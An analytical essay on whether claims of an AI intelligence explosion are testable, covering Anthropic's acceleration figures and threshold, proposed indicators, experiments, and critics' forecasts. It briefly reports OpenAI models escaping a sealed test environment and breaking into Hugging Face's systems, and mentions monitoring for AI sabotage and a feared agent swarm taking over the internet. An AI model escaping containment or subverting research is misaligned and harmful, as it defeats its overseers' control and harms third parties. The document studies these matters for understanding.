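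The table sets out what Anthropic told each audience over five months.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | What Anthropic said about AI speeding up AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | The public | AI that builds its own successors is plausible but uncertain |
| August 14 | The public and regulators | Research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | METR, in private | Just below twice as fast, and possibly more than twice |
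| Late September | The public, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| November 2 | Investors | The company may be about to reach its threshold |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz. None of these public figures was higher than the private one, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Anthropic inflates its numbers. The statement to investors contained the strongest claim about the present, but it was also the most recent and included no number.

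### Redactions and admissions

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Two weeks later, however, it redacted most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of acceleration.

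A company mainly worried about embarrassment would probably have been stricter with the review about misbehaving models. The contrast therefore supports Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to keep useful methods from competitors, although the October reviewers had seen much less secret material. But withholding evidence can also make a claim more impressive. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR thought the redactions left readers depending on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

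Anthropic has also volunteered bad news. In the August report, it disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of such reports but came to value them because the company revealed alarming things it did not have to. He sensibly adds that this assumes it is not leaving out the worst. The disclosures are good evidence that the risk reports are more than advertising, but they bear on the company's general honesty and hardly at all on self-improvement.

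OpenAI offers less to compare, because its draft share filing was confidential when the company announced it in June and outsiders had no prospectus to read. OpenAI also forecast in June that AI would design and train its own successors by March 2028. Yet in the technical documentation for GPT-6 Astra, it placed the model's debugging score below the level that indicates "High" capability in AI self-improvement. The forecast and the score can both be right, since the score covers only one model's present abilities. Still, like Anthropic, OpenAI speaks most boldly about future AI and more carefully where a claim about a current model could bring obligations.

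### Asking to be slowed down

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many signatories do not write their companies' publicity and would presumably lose money if development slowed. But they asked for the means to slow down later, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down now.

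Amodei went further in September, when, according to Ortutay, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. He also called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also let governments block risky training and make a company with a much stronger new model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next.

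Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", which matches his complaint that Anthropic wants rules that would sideline its competitors. The charge fits assessments and outside testing better than it fits the waiting period. Assessments and testing cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic, while the waiting period would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model. At Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 index points a year, even a complete halt of 90 days would set it back only about seven points, and the actual loss would be smaller because older models could go on helping. That loss would matter to a company in a close race, but it is modest for someone who fears an AI takeover within a year.

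The prospectus shows that the offer is conditional. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will bring in the evaluators on its own but will adopt the other measures only if the whole industry does. If nobody passes the laws, Anthropic gets credit for proposing them and gives up very little. But a sincere company might set the same condition, because less careful rivals would overtake it if it stopped alone. The condition is therefore consistent with both sincerity and promotion, and only a step that put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its competitors would distinguish them.

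### The price of speaking

On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

A statement that harms the speaker is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expected the harm. Amodei apparently did, because he had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. This is modest evidence that he believed what he said. But the subscribers' case also relies on the idea that companies can benefit when they all agree to compete less, which supports the critics.

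The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, is harder to attribute to the warnings. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. However, the FTC began the inquiry in the summer, before Amodei's September appeal, and was investigating how the companies treat consumers. They might have faced the same questions even if they had never mentioned self-improvement.

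Nolan recounts that President Trump announced in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The episode shows that the company sometimes accepts serious losses for a principle, which makes complete cynicism about its motives less plausible. But the dispute did not concern an intelligence explosion, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders believe that AI will soon improve itself.

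Internal documents could reveal much more than public statements. Lawsuits against tobacco companies produced memos showing how much the companies knew about the dangers of smoking while they publicly denied them. For AI companies, the most revealing documents would probably be ordinary plans, such as how many researchers they expect to employ in 2028 and when they expect AI to take over the research. If executives announced an explosion but privately planned for slow progress, their budgets would show the difference. The FTC's reported demands do not cover such plans. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea, since Congress could then also read the parts of METR's assessment that the company withheld.

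## Criteria for telling a testable forecast from a slogan

Seeing a company's budgets would settle little unless people had agreed beforehand what an intelligence explosion would look like in them. Chan and colleagues, who urge governments to prepare for one, concede in an endnote that defining it precisely is "tricky and remains an area for future work". Their own definition, years of advances compressed into months or less, covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in eleven months is about 2.2 times the old pace, only slightly more than METR measured at Anthropic, while ten years in one month is 120 times. People who accept the same definition could therefore disagree about whether an explosion has nearly begun or is far away.

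A claim needs seven things before anyone can check it properly:

1. A defined quantity. The same years of AI progress can look like diminishing returns on one scale and increasing returns on another, so a forecaster who has not chosen a scale can pick the flattering one afterward.
2. A baseline. METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months over the longer record, every 131 days if the count starts in 2023 and, according to Chan and colleagues, about every three months if it starts in 2024. A new doubling time of four months would be an acceleration compared with the first figure and a slowdown compared with the last.
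3. A threshold. Without one, "dramatic" can mean whatever the next measurement happens to be.
4. A date or a probability, and preferably both. A prediction without a date can never fail, and "most likely" covers both 51 and 99 percent.
5. A way to attribute the change to AI. Reasoning models made progress faster around 2024, when AI did little of the research, so speed alone does not reveal a feedback loop.
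6. An outcome that would count against the claim. If faster progress confirms an explosion and slower progress only postpones it, no evidence can change the forecaster's mind.
7. Access for outsiders to the data. Otherwise only the person who made the claim can tell whether it came true.

A testable forecast is not hard to write. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent probability that, before the end of 2028, one developer's models will gain 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index within three months. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on the company's version of the index, so this would be two years of progress at the old pace. The forecaster also requires that the developer's staff and research compute grew no faster than before, that research slows measurably when some teams go back to an older model, and that outside auditors see the records. If no three-month period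 meets these conditions by the end of 2028, the result counts against the forecaster.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The most detailed definition that a company has adopted is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The version in force since July 8 contains a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

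- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the rate it would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to the research.
- It is plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

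The policy defines "extended" as at least three generations of models, and doubling as fitting two years of normal progress into one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the pace means two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, since twice the input may produce less than twice the progress.

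This is far more precise than most talk of an explosion, but it has gaps. The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without specifying an index. METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from one index, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. The policy also gives no date for when AI began to contribute significantly. METR's baseline period ends in October 2025, eight months after Anthropic previewed Claude Code. If Claude had already sped up research by then, the true baseline is lower and the acceleration larger. Nobody can observe the rate that Anthropic "would otherwise expect". The baseline must cover three generations of models, but the policy sets no minimum length for the acceleration, so a single exceptional model might be enough.

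Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. If it had, it would have to commission an outside review of any risk report that it had significantly redacted. If it had crossed the threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. These obligations are useful, but they give the company a reason to conclude that it is still slightly below the threshold.

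The definition has changed often. Anthropic introduced a research threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified the language about doubling after readers pointed out problems, and in July it revised the threshold again, acknowledging in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Revising a safety rule in response to criticism is sensible, but a forecast that refers to the threshold has to specify which version.

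The July revision addressed the case where progress stays at ninefold a year but would have fallen to threefold without AI. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress has not sped up. It reasons that whatever is slowing progress may keep canceling AI's contribution. That makes sense for a rule meant to detect a runaway loop, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research before the test detected any acceleration.

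Cotra thinks the threshold has already been crossed. METR found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was the main reason it remained fast, which in her view satisfies the policy's tests of speed and cause. She also thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that researchers will speed up further as models improve. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But the policy counts doublings the company expects as well as those it observes, so on a literal reading, a company that thinks a doubling is imminent may already have met the first condition.

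METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurements are consistent with either answer. Cotra's reading is the better one for a safety rule, because a rule that requires certainty would trigger late. It would be a poor standard for announcing that an intelligence explosion had begun, because "plausible" is a weak test of cause and a doubled pace is the smallest speedup that the word "explosion" covers.

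### Fourteen indicators

Better data would narrow these disagreements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. Four concern only the oversight of AI: how often monitoring catches sabotage in tests, how models behave in misalignment evaluations, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. The other ten measure automation, and each could be misleading.

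| Indicator | Sign of more automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Scores rise | Test questions leaked into the training data |
| AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | AI alone does best | The tasks are tidier than real research |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster each year | People found a better method |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Staff report larger gains | Staff overestimate the help they get |
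| AI's role in high-stakes research decisions | AI contributes to more of them | Managers ask for its advice and ignore it |
| How researchers spend their time | They do less coding | The company reorganized its teams |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Headcount falls | The company is cutting costs |
| Distribution of compute | More goes to running AI internally | Staff use AI wastefully |
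| Compute's share of research spending | The share rises | Chips became more expensive |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | The list grows | The company became less careful |

Only one of the ten, the compute needed to reach a fixed score, measures the speed of progress directly. The rest measure how much of the work AI does or could do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against confusing the two in a note on Anthropic's figures. He argues that people can delegate a task without automating it, and automate tasks without automating the whole process. Even automating the whole process does not guarantee faster progress, let alone an explosion.

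The indicators are more useful together. Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed score begins to fall twice as fast, while headcount and research compute grow at their old rates and a rising share of that research compute runs AI systems. AI labor would be the most likely explanation, though no single indicator would show it.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues think companies will readily share strong benchmark scores for marketing and recruiting, and may leave out weak ones. Comparing AI alone with people working with AI is awkward for companies whatever the result. If people working with AI do far better, the result undermines the advertising for AI agents, and if AI alone does better, it may alarm the public. Standardized reporting would reduce selective publication, and governments could keep sensitive figures confidential or publish only industry-wide totals. Headcount, the distribution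 of compute and compute's share of spending would be relatively easy for companies to supply, and outsiders can already start estimating the first two from public sources.

### Experiments on data, compute and labor

Indicators show what happens when all the inputs change at once. Measuring what each input contributes requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Because historical estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, Ho and Whitfill propose several ways to do this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

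To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, a researcher could train models with every combination of an old or new algorithm and an old or new dataset. Suppose the new algorithm alone halves the compute needed for a given score, the new data alone cut it to an eighth, and both together cut it to a sixteenth. The data would then account for three of the four halvings. Ho and Whitfill say that finding most progress to come from better data could make a software-driven explosion less likely. An automated workforce cannot obtain new measurements just by writing code. The finding would matter less if AI systems had generated the better data themselves, because additional AI systems could then generate more of it.

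A second experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. The figures below assume that doubling both researchers and compute doubles the pace of discovery. If four times the compute makes a team twice as productive, compute and labor matter equally. With the stock of chips fixed, the central estimate of *r* for language models would then fall from 1.89 to about 0.95, and progress would slow down. If four times the compute makes a team only a third more productive, *r* would fall only to about 1.5, and progress would accelerate. Progress would accelerate as long as four times the compute made a team less than about 1.9 times as productive.

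Cunningham and colleagues would also randomize labor, but giving some teams many more researchers is expensive, so they suggest using AI labor instead. It costs less and is closer to what the forecasts describe. Labor can replace experiments if teams with ten times as many agents and the same chips discover much more, but not if the agents mostly wait for chips. They also want a randomized trial of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. Its results would replace the staff surveys in their estimate of the loop's strength.

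Ho and Whitfill's remaining proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, a shortage of chips is less of an obstacle, and if many fail, extra researchers need extra compute. The answer would help choose between Whitfill and Wu's two models, which led to opposite conclusions. But completing the test requires a training run of the largest size, which only a few companies can afford.

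The experiments would study today's researchers working with a few times more compute or help, so even clear results could not show directly what millions of automated researchers would do. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the models used to extrapolate may be wrong. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. The commenter would rather study what prevents AI from doing the real work, such as its need for many examples and its inability to keep learning on the job. A dated forecast of an explosion needs both that research, which would help predict when full automation arrives, and the experiments, which concern what happens afterward.

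### "In the singularity"

On July 25, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He said he had been waiting for it his whole life and thought it would be "hugely positive." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered him in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Vernor Vinge's singularity, as they describe it, involves machines that repeatedly improve themselves and that exceed human intelligence. They argue that OpenAI's systems do neither. A language model's internal numbers do not change while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. Making it smarter takes another training run, with chips, energy and data that people have selected.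 Riemer and Peter accept that AI generates training data and writes code for these runs, but point out that people still start and direct the work.

The objection about frozen numbers is weak, because a feedback loop can run from one model to the next without any model changing itself. The objection about human direction is stronger, but it describes the present and would no longer hold if a company let its AI systems plan, run and approve the development of a successor.

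They also argue that human and machine intelligence are too different to rank on a single scale. AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting contracts but fails at things any child can do, so they say that asking which is more intelligent "does not compute". If they are right, Altman's remark is undefined rather than false, at least as far as it depends on machines surpassing people. Their own statement that machine intelligence does not exceed ours would also be undefined.

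Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives who use the word have defined it, as far as he knows. He therefore tries several definitions:

- If the singularity means technology growing beyond human control, people can still switch AI off, and a person at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the break-in.
- If it means people merging with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil told *Time*, that has clearly not happened.
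- If it means that nobody can see into the future any longer, Marcus does not think that point has arrived either.
- If it means a machine that far surpasses every person, as in Good's argument, he calls the idea "laughable".

This is a fair way to test a vague claim, and Altman's fails under all four definitions. But those definitions all describe possible results of an intelligence explosion, and none measures whether AI research is accelerating. Altman would be right under a weaker definition, in which the singularity begins once AI helps substantially to build better AI. Because he didn't say which definition he meant, he could generate excitement with a strong one and defend his claim with the weaker one if challenged.

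### Skeptics under the same rules

Marcus also makes a forecast in the same essay. He writes that superintelligence may come someday, but "most likely not this decade". That sets a deadline at the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how people count decades. For a threshold, he points to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which an AI as good as the best human should be able to do. He counted no more than two that current AI could do, but he wrote soon after Altman's remark and before the autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics, so the count may be out of date. Anyone can check whether a public system does a given task, and a system that did all ten by 2029 would be strong evidence against him. His forecast could still come true during an intelligence explosion, if AI research became ten times faster while AI kept failing at some of the ten tasks.

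Newport says that superintelligent machines are many key technical innovations away and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He gives no date, and nobody can count innovations that haven't been made yet. He would be wrong if someone built a superintelligent machine mainly by scaling up language models, but he could respond to any lesser advance by saying that key innovations are still needed.

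In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) stand between enthusiasts and dismissive critics. They call AI transformative, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by the progress of its capabilities. They also want society to rely on many defenses against AI's risks and to put more effort into resilience, the defense they consider most neglected.

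The position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Electricity changed nearly everything, so even enormous changes from AI would fit this view. Only the speed of those changes could count against it, and Kapoor and colleagues do not specify how fast would be too fast. They could also be right about society even if AI research sped up explosively, because hospitals and courts might still take years to change. To their credit, they are founding a nonprofit laboratory, STABL, to gather evidence on recursive self-improvement and on what holds back AI's effects.

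In his note on Anthropic's figures, Narayanan makes a sharper prediction. He recalls that a year earlier many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and by his account they release software moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects the same in other mental work, with no sudden break, because people will still do the hard-to-define work between tasks even if AI does every task they can specify. On Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero.

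The table applies the seven criteria to both sides. "Not needed" means that the claim concerns what AI can do, whatever the cause.

| Claim | Quantity | Baseline | Threshold | Date or probability | Attribution to AI | Could fail | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's argument | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Kurzweil's dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
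| "AI 2027" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic's threshold | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Altman: "in the singularity" | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Marcus: "not this decade" | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Newport: many innovations away | No | No | No | No | Not needed | Partly | Partly |
| Kapoor and colleagues: institutions set the pace | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
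| Narayanan: no sudden break | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

I. J. Good set a clear standard for the ultraintelligent machine but none for the explosion that was supposed to follow, and he gave a date only for the machine.

Kurzweil's forecast does well on these criteria because of its hardware calculation. If the world's computers reach a billion times the capacity of all human brains in 2045 but life goes on much as before, that calculation will have been right even though the singularity didn't happen. Measuring computing power also can't show that AI improved itself.

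"AI 2027" meets the criteria best. It set dated milestones, and its authors graded their own predictions when progress fell behind schedule. They have since moved their dates several times, which is legitimate as long as readers grade each version separately. The scenario is weakest on attribution, because estimates of how much AI speeds up research rely heavily on private data and staff reports.

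A claim that scores poorly on these criteria may still be true. Good's claim could be true, and so could the view of Kapoor and colleagues, which scores hardly better than Altman's remark. Anthropic's threshold doesn't need a date, because it is a rule for responding to an event, not a prediction that the event will happen.

Several of the vaguer claims would become testable with the addition of a number or two. Narayanan could predict, for example, that Anthropic's pace will stay below three times its 2024–25 baseline for a year after AI takes over 90 percent of the tasks on the company's chart. He may resist such a test, since he argues in the same note that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. But if nobody can measure progress as it happens, he can't know for years whether his own prediction has held.
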